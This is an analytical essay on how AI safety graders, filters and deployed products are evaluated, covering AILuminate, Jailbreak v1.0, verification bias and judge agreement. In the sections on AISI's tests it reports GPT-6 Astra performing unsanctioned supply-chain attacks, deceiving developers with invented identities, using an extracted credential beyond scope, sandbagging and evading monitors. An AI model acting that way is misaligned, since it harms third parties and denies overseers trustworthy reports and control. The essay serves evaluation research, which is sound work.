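AILuminate is the best-documented safety benchmark that uses a panel as its grader. Its trial version relied on Llama Guard alone. MLCommons then developed version 1.0 with the AI Verify Foundation. According to MLCommons, the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. Each product receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

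Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single ready-made grader could be biased, especially towards systems from its own developer, so they wanted a jury of several models. They considered guard models (Llama Guard, WildGuard, AegisGuard and ShieldGemma) as well as general models such as Llama and Mistral. Two contractors supplied human labels for chatbot responses. Three people judged each response, and the majority decided its label. MLCommons then fine-tuned some of the models on these labels and gave others written instructions.

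Each model's label passes through an adjustable threshold based on entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is. If $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to each of the two labels, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A model that assigns 99% probability to one verdict has an entropy of about 0.06, and one that is evenly split between two verdicts has the maximum, about 0.69. Changing the threshold makes a model flag more or fewer responses as violations. MLCommons chose the rule that combines the models' verdicts into one mainly to minimise missed violations, and accepted a high false-alarm rate.

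AILuminate keeps its panel's choice of models, fine-tuning data and combining rule secret. A developer who had the panel could install it as a filter and block everything it would flag. The product would then get a perfect score while letting through every harmful response the panel misses. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list this among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people, and rate its severity at 0.9 out of 1. The reasoning test WinoGrande avoids the problem without secrecy because it compares answers with a fixed key, which no product has a legitimate reason to contain. A safety grader closely resembles a useful filter, so secrecy may be the only practical protection. McGregor and colleagues gave AILuminate the best overall score of the 26 benchmarks they assessed, though some of them had also worked on it.

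Keeping the panel secret stops people from copying it on purpose, but it also hides accidental overlap. Several of the candidates are public guard models that companies install as filters, and MLCommons tested some products through their developers' own interfaces, where such filters may have been running. If a product and the panel both used Llama Guard, the product could get too high a grade, and no one outside MLCommons could find out. AILuminate grades products relative to a reference system, which cancels errors that affect all products equally, but a blind spot the panel shares with one product's filter benefits only that product. MLCommons could check for overlap if developers told it in confidence which filters they use.

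The newest benchmark in the family, Jailbreak v1.0, was released in October 2026 and discloses somewhat more about its grader. Maple and colleagues describe the grading steps, the scoring rules and the panel's error rates, but only authorised reviewers can see the component models, their prompts, the thresholds and the combining rule. The one outside review that Maple and colleagues mention covered the attacks, not the grader.

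The published error rates show why someone should examine the grader as well. On human-labelled responses, the panel missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. These rates can't both hold on the benchmark, because a grader with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses. The panel flagged only 11.1% of responses to plain prompts and 18.7% of responses to attacks. The human-labelled responses must differ from the benchmark's in some way that affects the grader, so its miss rate on the benchmark could be well above or below 16.4%.

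MLCommons also has a rule against testing any model that serves as a grader or helps to create attacks, but a version of Qwen 2.5 that had helped to write the prompts for one attack was among the eight tested systems. The same checkpoint was listed under a slightly different name, and MLCommons noticed only after running the tests. It disclosed the overlap, calculated that the model's grade would have been the same without it, and plans to compare checkpoints instead of names in future. Because the attack models are secret, no outsider could have found the mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the panel secret from developers but let an outside reviewer compare it with each product's filters and publish the result.

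### The same model family with another prompt

The easiest way to add a second grader is to give the filter's model new instructions, but a new prompt won't help if the model doesn't know, for example, a piece of drug slang. Yang's experiments include two graders built on DeepSeek-V3. One used a short prompt that offered four verdicts and raised a false alarm on 3.2% of safe actions in the larger test set. The other used a different prompt inside NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software and raised a false alarm on 98.4% of them. It missed no dangerous actions, but only because it flagged almost everything. The new prompt and software moved the threshold for flagging an action, but there is no sign that they helped the model recognise anything new.

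Giving the grader information that the filter lacks can help more than giving it different instructions. When an attacker disguises a request, the deployed filter receives only the disguised version. The grader in Jailbreak v1.0 also receives the original plain request, which makes an answer in code words easier to recognise. It decodes unusual formats before scoring, and it gives separate scores for treating the harmful act as acceptable and for providing practical help. A response that condemns bomb-making and then explains how to do it gets the worst score for practical help and counts as a violation.

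The grader first checks for refusals and treats a clear refusal as safe. If its refusal detector has the same weakness to apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found, the grader could pass a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

A grader from the same model family as the filter is adequate for quick checks during development. For a published result about a filtered product, such a grader needs some information the filter didn't have, and an unrelated grader should check a sample.

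### Using one grader for training and another for testing

Overlap can also arise when developers train a model to score well with a particular grader. The model learns the grader's quirks along with the intended behaviour, so that grader will rate it too highly.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) avoided this by swapping graders between training and testing. Plaut had 27 models attempt 144 agent tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Two graders, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, scored each of the 3,888 attempts from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four open-weight models, three of which were among the 27, to prefer the higher-scoring attempts. GPT-5 mini tested the models trained on Qwen's scores, and Qwen tested those trained on GPT-5 mini's, always on tasks left out of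 training. After a second round of training for helpfulness alone, the models kept 84% of their safety gains.

The swap kept a model from getting a high score just by exploiting one grader's quirks. But both graders used the same prompt and the same prepared list of risks for each task, so both could miss a risk that wasn't on the list. Also, a smaller Qwen model simulated the tools, generating the result of each action, so the graders did not score real outcomes. Plaut found that the choice of simulator made little difference to the scores.

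HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark for automated jailbreak attacks, provided a classifier based on Llama 2 for scoring final results and another based on Mistral for developing attacks and defences. This let developers improve their methods without tuning them to the final grader. Both classifiers were public, however, so only good practice prevented someone from using the final one early. The makers of a filter can apply the same idea by labelling its training data with one model and testing it with an unrelated one.

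### The case for overlap

There are good reasons to let the grader and the filter share something. The best filter may also be the best available grader, especially for rare subjects such as nerve agents, where perhaps only one developer has realistic training examples. Independence can't compensate for a very weak grader. If a grader misses 60% of harmful outputs, independently of the filter, it finds 40 of the 100 that got through, fewer than the 45 found by grader A. Specialised classifiers can also be more robust. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a dedicated safety classifier withstood superficial changes to a text better than general chat models with grading instructions.

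It is even harder to do without a shared policy text. If the filter's policy permits medical advice and the grader's forbids it, the evaluation will count many responses as misses that the filter was never meant to block. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter that takes its categories from AILuminate, and gives comparability with other filters, a related concern, as the reason.

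These arguments justify sharing the policy and using the filter's model to grade a bare model, where it would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful responses. But it would catch none of the 100 that get past the filter, so the arguments don't justify using it to grade the filtered product. A different grader need not be weak, because it can be larger and slower than a filter, which must work in a fraction of a second and rarely bother ordinary users. It can also flag doubtful cases for a person to read. A developer with only one good set of expert examples could train the filter on half of them and build the grader from the other half, using a different base model. Both would probably be a little less accurate, but the grader would have a chance of finding what the filter missed.

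## Testing the system in the form in which it is deployed

A grader that shares nothing with the filter can still end up labelling the outputs of the wrong system. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes having OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A model succeeded if it recovered the hash, a scrambled form, of an administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

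Polite or disguised wording can't affect whether a model has the hash, so the grading was about as sound as grading can be. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The results therefore don't measure what OpenAI's customers can do with Astra.

### Three test conditions

An evaluator can test the bare model, the filters alone, or the deployed configuration. Each supports a different claim.

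| Test condition | What the evaluator measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Harmful outputs with no external filter running | What could happen if the filters fail or the weights leak |
| Filters alone | Misses and false alarms on texts with known labels | How the filters perform on those texts |
| Deployed configuration | Harmful outputs that reach the user | What users can obtain with the prompts and effort tested |

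A bare model usually still refuses many dangerous requests, because its developer trained it to. Someone who stole the weights could remove most of those refusals with further training. To estimate the harm from a leak, an evaluator should therefore also test a version of the model that hardly refuses anything.

Testing the filters alone takes few resources, and an evaluator can repeat it thousands of times on stored examples. But it can't show whether the main model would ever produce texts like these examples, or whether the product sends every output through the filters.

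Most readers of a safety report care about the deployed system, but a good result from testing it could be due to either the model or the filter. Suppose 0.1% of a product's responses are harmful. The bare model might produce harmful responses 0.1% of the time with a filter that does nothing, or 20% of the time with a filter that catches nearly all of them. In the second case, the product depends on its filter for safety, and a single new way around the filter could suddenly make it far more dangerous.

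Some defences take time to work. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse followed by action against those responsible. If the third layer takes a day to catch an attacker, a one-hour test of the product won't measure it.

### Why the rates don't multiply

The harmful response rate of the deployed configuration can be calculated from separate tests of the bare model and the filter only if the filter misses the model's harmful responses as often as it misses the labelled examples. In that case, if 2% of the bare model's responses are harmful and the filter misses 7.8% of harmful texts, the harmful responses that get through should make up about 0.16% of all responses (2% × 7.8%).

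Suppose that harmful texts are either plainly worded or disguised, and that the filter misses 2% of the plain ones and 60% of the disguised ones. Most of the labelled examples are plain. The model, however, has learned to refuse plain requests, so most of its harmful responses are disguised:

| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the filter | 18 | 60 | 78 (7.8%) |
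| Harmful among 10,000 responses from the bare model | 20 | 180 | 200 (2%) |
| Missed by the filter | 0.4 | 108 | About 108 (54%) |

Multiplying the two rates predicts 16 harmful responses reaching users. The true number is 108, nearly seven times as many. In general, if $h$ is the bare model's harmful rate, $q_k$ is the share of its harmful responses that are of kind $k$, and $m_k$ is the filter's miss rate for that kind, then

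$$\text{harmful rate after filtering} = h \sum_k q_k m_k$$

The labelled examples give an average of the same miss rates $m_k$, but weighted by how common each kind is among those examples. Multiplying can therefore understate or overstate the danger. It would have overstated it if all 200 harmful responses in the example had been plain, because the filter would have let through only 4 of them.

An evaluation seems more likely to understate risk than to overstate it when a developer uses the same collection of harmful requests to train both the model's refusals and the filter. The model then tends to comply with harmful requests unlike those in the collection, which the filter has never learned to recognise either.

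Running the filter on the bare model's harmful responses would give the right miss rate, 54%, for those prompts. But users of a filtered product can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 7.8% chance of getting past the filter, at least one would get past it about 80% of the time. The model would still have to give a useful answer, and a request garbled enough to fool the filter might confuse the model too. Finding out which effect is stronger requires testing the filter and model together.

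Testing the whole product can also reveal faults that don't look serious on their own. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker, then got past the product's protections by combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent.

### Results before and after mitigation

Developers often publish results for only one of these conditions. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue for publishing results from both before and after the developer adds any mitigations (safety measures). By their definition, refusal training counts as a mitigation, so a bare model that refuses dangerous requests is already partly mitigated.

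Results before mitigation show what an attacker could get from the model if every safeguard failed, but not whether the safeguards work. That requires results after mitigation. If a report gives only those, however, a reader can't tell whether the product is safe because its safeguards work or because its model isn't yet capable of much harm. The difference matters because the next version may be more capable and have the same safeguards.

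When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in 2025, OpenAI had published results from before and after mitigation for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not published results after mitigation, while Google had published only results after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. These models and the scores in the team's case study are now obsolete, but the study is still a useful illustration of the method.

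They measured each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with multiple-choice questions, then turned the questions into realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon and counted how often the model complied:

| Model (2025 results) | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
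| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models look similar on compliance alone. But o1 knew much more chemistry, so a jailbreak or theft of its weights would have been worse. Bowen and colleagues therefore judged that o1 looked safe to offer through a controlled service as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, while Claude and Gemini might have been safe even with broader access. They set the thresholds at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and say that both are arbitrary.

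The knowledge scores are only a stand-in for results before mitigation, because the team had no access to models without safeguards and used questions harmless enough not to trigger any filter. A model can answer such questions correctly and still be unable to guide someone through making a weapon. It can also answer them poorly and still be able to give that guidance, if the questions miss the relevant knowledge. The team therefore wants government institutes to get access to the unmitigated models.

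### What AISI's test of Astra measured

AISI has such access for some models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test conducted before the model's release in September. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people install. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope. The tool Petri used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so no action affected a real system. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to measure what the model attempts "with no interventions".

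According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

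These results are good evidence that Astra's training didn't reliably keep it within its instructions. Customers rarely ask for anything like these scenarios, and the product has classifiers designed to block this behaviour, so the results don't mean that 29.2% of any customer's sessions will include an attack.

A reader also cannot calculate the product's rate by multiplying the 29.2% by a classifier's miss rate, because an attack takes many steps and the classifier may check each one. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the classifier misses 70% of harmful steps, and a single block ends the attack. If the misses are independent, all ten steps get through in 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of attacks, and the product's rate is about 0.8% of runs. If the classifier instead recognises every step of some attacks and no step of the others, 70% of attacks get through, and the rate is about 20%. A real agent might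 also respond to a block by trying another method, which neither calculation allows for.

The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate, because AISI tested them in the same kind of simulation. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the opposite result, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages.

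Both results can be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary office work and worse in a hacking exercise, where the task is to attack systems. However, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain part of the drop from 73 flags to 34.

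### When a model update breaks the filter

A result for the deployed configuration can stop being valid when the developer updates the main model, even if the filter stays the same. This is most likely with probes and other filters that use the model's activations, because those activations change with every update. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind for GPT-5.6.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a failure with a filter for toxic comments. They took 10,000 public comments rated by crowdworkers and used small Qwen models to turn each into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents the text. They trained a simple classifier on some of the embeddings, then tested it, unchanged, on others to which they had added random noise to imitate a model update.

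The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a toxic comment above a harmless one, fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. A developer who monitored confidence alone might not have noticed that the filter had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues, whose paper is on the list for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, describe the noise as tiny, equivalent to turning each embedding by about one degree. Their formula for random noise implies a much larger change. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, and the embedding as a whole has length 1. The noise therefore has a typical length of

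$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$$

and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. It is much less surprising that a classifier fails after a change of that size.

They also report that the classifier failed when they shifted every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. This result is hard to explain, because such a shift adds nearly the same number to every score and so should leave the ranking of the comments, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged.

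Unlike random noise, which destroys information about the text, a real update may also only move that information to a different place in the model's activations, where a retrained filter could find it. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the change in real updates as an open question, so we can't infer from their experiment how often updates break filters. The experiment does show that a filter can fail without a large fall in confidence.

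They recommend treating each filter as specific to one version of the model, and retraining and retesting it at every update. This advice is sound even if real updates turn out to be gentler. The retest can be as simple as running one set of labelled examples through the old and new models, each with its own filter, at the thresholds in use, and comparing the misses.

### Test accounts that get different treatment

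Evaluators don't always use the same service as the public. In an account of an incident during its cyber tests in July 2026, AISI explains that it can disable developers' filters, as a trusted testing partner, to bring out a model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI gives the same reason for the exemption. This is a legitimate way to test a model without its filters, and AISI states that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

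Switching off a filter for a test also makes the test more dangerous, so whoever does it has to contain the model in some other way. The agents had internet access, and during the evaluation some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that 2 of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

The exemption makes the result misleading when the evaluator doesn't know about it or forgets to report it. A developer might exempt a test account from filtering to keep an experiment running, and months later another team might use the same account to test the product. That team would then report the unfiltered model's rate as the product's.

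A test account can also get stricter treatment than an ordinary account. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account may well get that account flagged, and later tests would then measure a more cautious system than an attacker with a new account would face.

To check for both kinds of special treatment, an evaluator can open several ordinary accounts and send a few prompts from each, including some that the filter should certainly block. If the test account gets different responses from the ordinary ones, its results don't describe what the public gets.

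An evaluator can get results for both the bare model and the product from a single run by having the filter record what it would block without blocking anything. This suits single questions and answers. It works less well for agents, because a real block would change what the agent did next.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when a test uses the right accounts and filters, the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra simulations. OpenAI also names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its own alignment tests of Astra.

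Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests, misbehaves at rate $a$ when it recognises one, and misbehaves at rate $b$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests overall, but recognises 80% of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in 5% of the rest. But recognising tests can also raise the measured rate. A model that believes nothing in a simulation is real might attack simulated targets that it would leave alone in real life. If it recognised 80% of tests, misbehaved in 1.25% of those and never misbehaved otherwise, its measured rate would also be 1%. AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but AISI's figure of 29.2% could overestimate or underestimate how often it would.

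Hiding a test from the system being tested is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra can sandbag without its monitors noticing when testers push it to, and that it can sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. More worryingly, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Astra had quietly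 underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

Sandbagging undermines the main use of a bare-model test, which is to estimate how much harm a model could do without filters. It can only make a model look less capable, so successes are stronger evidence than failures. Astra's successes on Zero Energy prove that it could solve that network under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures probably reflect weaker abilities, but they don't prove it, because sandbagging could also cause failures.

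Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks. They can also compare runs where the model mentions that it may be in a test with runs where it doesn't. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol had.

### What to record, and when to test again

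A reader can match a result to a product only if the report describes the system under test in detail. AISI's Zero Energy test is a good model for such a record. The details below come from Mathur and from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

| What to record | Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| Model versions | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Filters and thresholds | Safeguards disabled |
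| Tools and access | A Linux machine on the network, with no login credentials and no internet |
| Environment | A small simulated network with automated protection but no defenders responding to the attack |
| Measure of success | Recovering the administrator's password hash |
| Runs and cost | 12 runs for each Astra model; a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Departures from the plan | A network error gave the models access to internal services from the start; one run ended early |

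The last row is easy to leave out but can matter as much as the others. Because of the network error, the models never had to break in from outside, so the test provides less evidence about that step than AISI intended.

The record of a product test also needs the system prompt, every filter's version and threshold, the dates, and how the prompts reached the model. The developer's app, its interface for programmers and another company's cloud service may all offer the same model with different filters. The evaluator should also report what kind of account they used, whether it had any exemptions, and whether the developer changed anything during the test. If the developer won't disclose a threshold, the evaluator can record that and the date, so that later readers know the result may describe an older setting.

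After release, a change to any item in the record is a reason to test again. Repeating the old prompts shows whether the change made the product more vulnerable to known attacks. OpenAI does this for Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. New prompts are also necessary, because a developer can fix every known jailbreak without making new ones harder to find.

Use after release also provides evidence that no test can. OpenAI monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools. Its monitors can have blind spots like any other grader, so people should also regularly label a random sample of the exchanges that neither the filters nor the monitors flagged. They should continue even when the product hasn't changed, because attackers try new methods and ordinary users find new uses.

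## Measuring what the grader misses and what a clean result then shows

Labelling outputs that nobody flagged also lets an evaluator measure the grader's conditional miss rate, which the grader's own flags can't reveal.

### Labelling outputs that both passed

The evaluator runs the deployed configuration, keeps the outputs that the filter let through, and records the grader's verdict on each. From these outputs the evaluator draws a random sample, including ones that the grader labelled safe. People then label the sample without seeing what the filter or the grader decided. The evaluator counts the outputs that people found harmful and, among them, the joint misses, which are the ones the grader had passed:

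$$\text{estimated conditional miss rate} = \frac{\text{joint misses}}{\text{all harmful outputs in the sample}}$$

If people find 100 harmful outputs and the grader passed 55 of them, its estimated miss rate is 55%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 65%. If it passed 11 of 20, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from 32% to 77%. A report should therefore give the interval, or at least both counts.

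Finding 100 harmful outputs takes the most work. In the running example, 100 of the 99,100 outputs that passed the filter were harmful, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The evaluator can find more by using tougher prompts. If 1 in 20 of the outputs that pass is harmful with those prompts, labeling 2,000 of them yields about 100 harmful ones. But the estimate applies to ordinary use only if the grader misses a similar share of the harmful outputs there.

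Even when the verdicts are hidden, labellers will soon expect every output to be safe if a batch contains only outputs that the filter and grader both passed. Mixing in blocked and flagged outputs prevents this. Adding outputs already known to be harmful also prevents it, and shows how often the labellers themselves miss harmful outputs.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a grader with fallible labellers measures how often it agrees with them, not how often it is right. An evaluator who knows the labellers' error rates can correct for them, but the correction assumes that the labellers and the grader err independently. False alarms by labellers matter most when harm is rare. If labellers wrongly call 0.5% of safe outputs harmful, 2,000 safe outputs produce about 10 apparent misses by the grader, so a second person should check each apparent miss.

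Yang and colleagues' study of Chinese prompts shows how to divide labeling between AI models and experts. Three models proposed labels, and experts inspected 80% of the responses on which all three disagreed, 40% of those on which only two agreed, and 20% of those on which all three agreed. Inspecting some of the unanimous cases gives the experts a chance to find errors that all three models share. But the other 80% of unanimous cases kept the models' label, so most such errors would remain in the reference labels.

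The labels still revealed a weakness in all seven safety classifiers the team tested. Some prompts asked for lines of text whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. The best classifier caught 13.8% of the unsafe responses to these prompts, and the worst caught 0.7%. If any two of the seven served as filter and grader, the filter would miss at least 86.2% of these responses. Even if the filter missed everything the grader caught, the grader would catch at most 13.8 / 86.2 = 16% of what the filter missed. The grader's conditional miss rate for this kind of output would therefore be at least 84%.

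People need to label only part of the test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) checks whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a set limit by combining a small random sample that has reference labels with a larger set labeled only by a judge model. The small sample shows how often the judge errs, so it must include responses the judge called safe.

### Why labelling only flagged outputs reveals no misses

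Many evaluators check a grader by reading what it flagged. Every harmful output they find this way is one the grader caught, so the grader's miss rate appears to be zero. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, the 55 joint misses are among the 98,956 outputs that nobody read.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. As *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains, it arises when patients who test positive are more likely to receive the reference standard than patients who test negative, for instance because the reference standard is invasive. The study then overestimates the share of sick patients that the test detects and underestimates the share of healthy patients that it clears.

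Using a weaker reference for the negative results causes a related bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the reference examination, an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later sign of a clot. A safety evaluation does the same if experts label the flagged outputs and a weaker model labels the rest.

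Labelling a few unflagged outputs makes a correction possible, but the correction may be poor. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, the standard corrections fail when the test misses few cases. In the running example, for instance, a random sample of 1,000 of the 98,956 unflagged outputs contains no joint miss about 57% of the time, and the estimated conditional miss rate is then zero. If the sample contains one, it represents about 99 in the full set, and the estimate is 69%. No sample of this size can give an estimate near the true 55%. Reporting an interval would at least make this uncertainty visible, because a sample with no joint misses is compatible with nearly 300 among all the unflagged outputs.

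### What "A Coin Flip for Safety" measured

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how this choice limits even a large study. Its researchers used five kinds of attack to send 100 harmful requests to four open-weight chat models. They compared 6,642 human labels of the responses with the verdicts of four judge models, including Llama Guard 3. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

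People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. The researchers filtered the responses this way because one attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most of the responses are refusals or irrelevant text. But the filter excluded any harmful response that StrongREJECT scored as safe, so the study can't estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed. It can show misses by the other four judges, but only on responses that StrongREJECT scored as harmful.

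The selection of responses also helps explain the near-chance accuracy. It removed plain refusals, which most judges would probably recognise as safe, and kept harmless responses that one judge had already labelled harmful. The same judges could be far more accurate on the full set of responses. I read the result as a warning about hard cases, not as a measure of judges' general accuracy.

The study gives strong evidence that judges overstate the success of attacks. People checked 6,642 flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, so more than three quarters of these flags were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit a harmless majority.

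Best-of-N benefits most from such errors because it keeps trying until a judge reports success. If a judge raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000. An evaluator who counts one flag as a successful attack would report that the model had failed even if it had never produced anything harmful. In the study's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after correction.

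The researchers' correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This removes false alarms but doesn't count the harmful responses the judge missed, so it can only lower the figure. That may be enough to establish whether an attack works, but establishing whether a product is safe also requires labels for the responses the judge passed.

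### Why high agreement can mislead

Comparing two graders is cheaper than paying people to label responses, but both graders can be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request and still consistently disagreed with the human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items that all nine of its judge models got wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

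Two graders can also agree often by chance when most outputs are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It uses the same formula as error consistency, the measure used earlier to compare models' exam answers, but calculates expected agreement from how often each grader uses each label.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, a platform for testing models that accept text, images, audio and video, used GPT-5.2 as the judge. They compared its labels with those of WildGuard, first on direct requests and then on attacks that take several turns of conversation. The chance column below follows from the published agreement and kappa:

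| Responses, and what counts as harmful | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, full compliance only | 98.3% | 95% | 0.65 |
| Multi-turn attacks, full compliance only | 62.1% | 47% | 0.28 |
| Direct requests, full or partial compliance | 97.3% | 94% | 0.56 |
| Multi-turn attacks, full or partial compliance | 77.9% | 53% | 0.53 |

WildGuard and GPT-5.2 agreed on 98.3% of the 1,175 responses to direct requests, but two graders that ignored the text and labelled nearly everything safe would agree on about 95%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 labelled about 37 of the responses as full compliance, and that WildGuard passed about 18 of those as safe. If GPT-5.2 was right, WildGuard missed nearly half of the harmful responses.

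The fall to 62.1% is less alarming than it looks, because Wang and colleagues deliberately included many harmful responses in the multi-turn sample, which makes chance agreement much lower. WildGuard also tends to count partial compliance as harmful. When GPT-5.2's partial-compliance labels are counted as harmful too, kappa is nearly the same for direct requests (0.56) and multi-turn attacks (0.53), although agreement falls by 19 percentage points. An evaluator who compares kappas must therefore check that both graders use the same threshold for harm and that the samples are similar.

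Neither grader provides ground truth, so Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's labels with human labels on 140 responses. They selected 50 responses that GPT-5.2 had labeled full compliance, 50 it had labeled partial compliance and 40 with other labels. Human labelers confirmed 29 of the 50 full-compliance labels and found two more cases of full compliance among the other 90 responses. GPT-5.2 therefore appears to have identified 29 of 31 cases, or 94%.

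But the 90 responses represent a much larger share of all responses than the 50 do, so each miss should count for more. Wang and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the actual mix and got an accuracy of 98% and a kappa of 0.67. Those two figures imply that GPT-5.2 caught only about 82% of the responses with full compliance, which puts the miss rate at around 18% instead of 6%. This estimate is rough because it depends on just two misses. Oversampling flagged responses is a sensible way to save labels, as long as the evaluator reweights the miss rate as well as the accuracy.

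Two people who both labelled 50 of these responses also disagreed on some of them. Their kappa was 0.56 for full compliance and 0.69 when partial compliance counted too, so an evaluator who uses the broader definition will probably get more consistent labels.

### When people may not read the data

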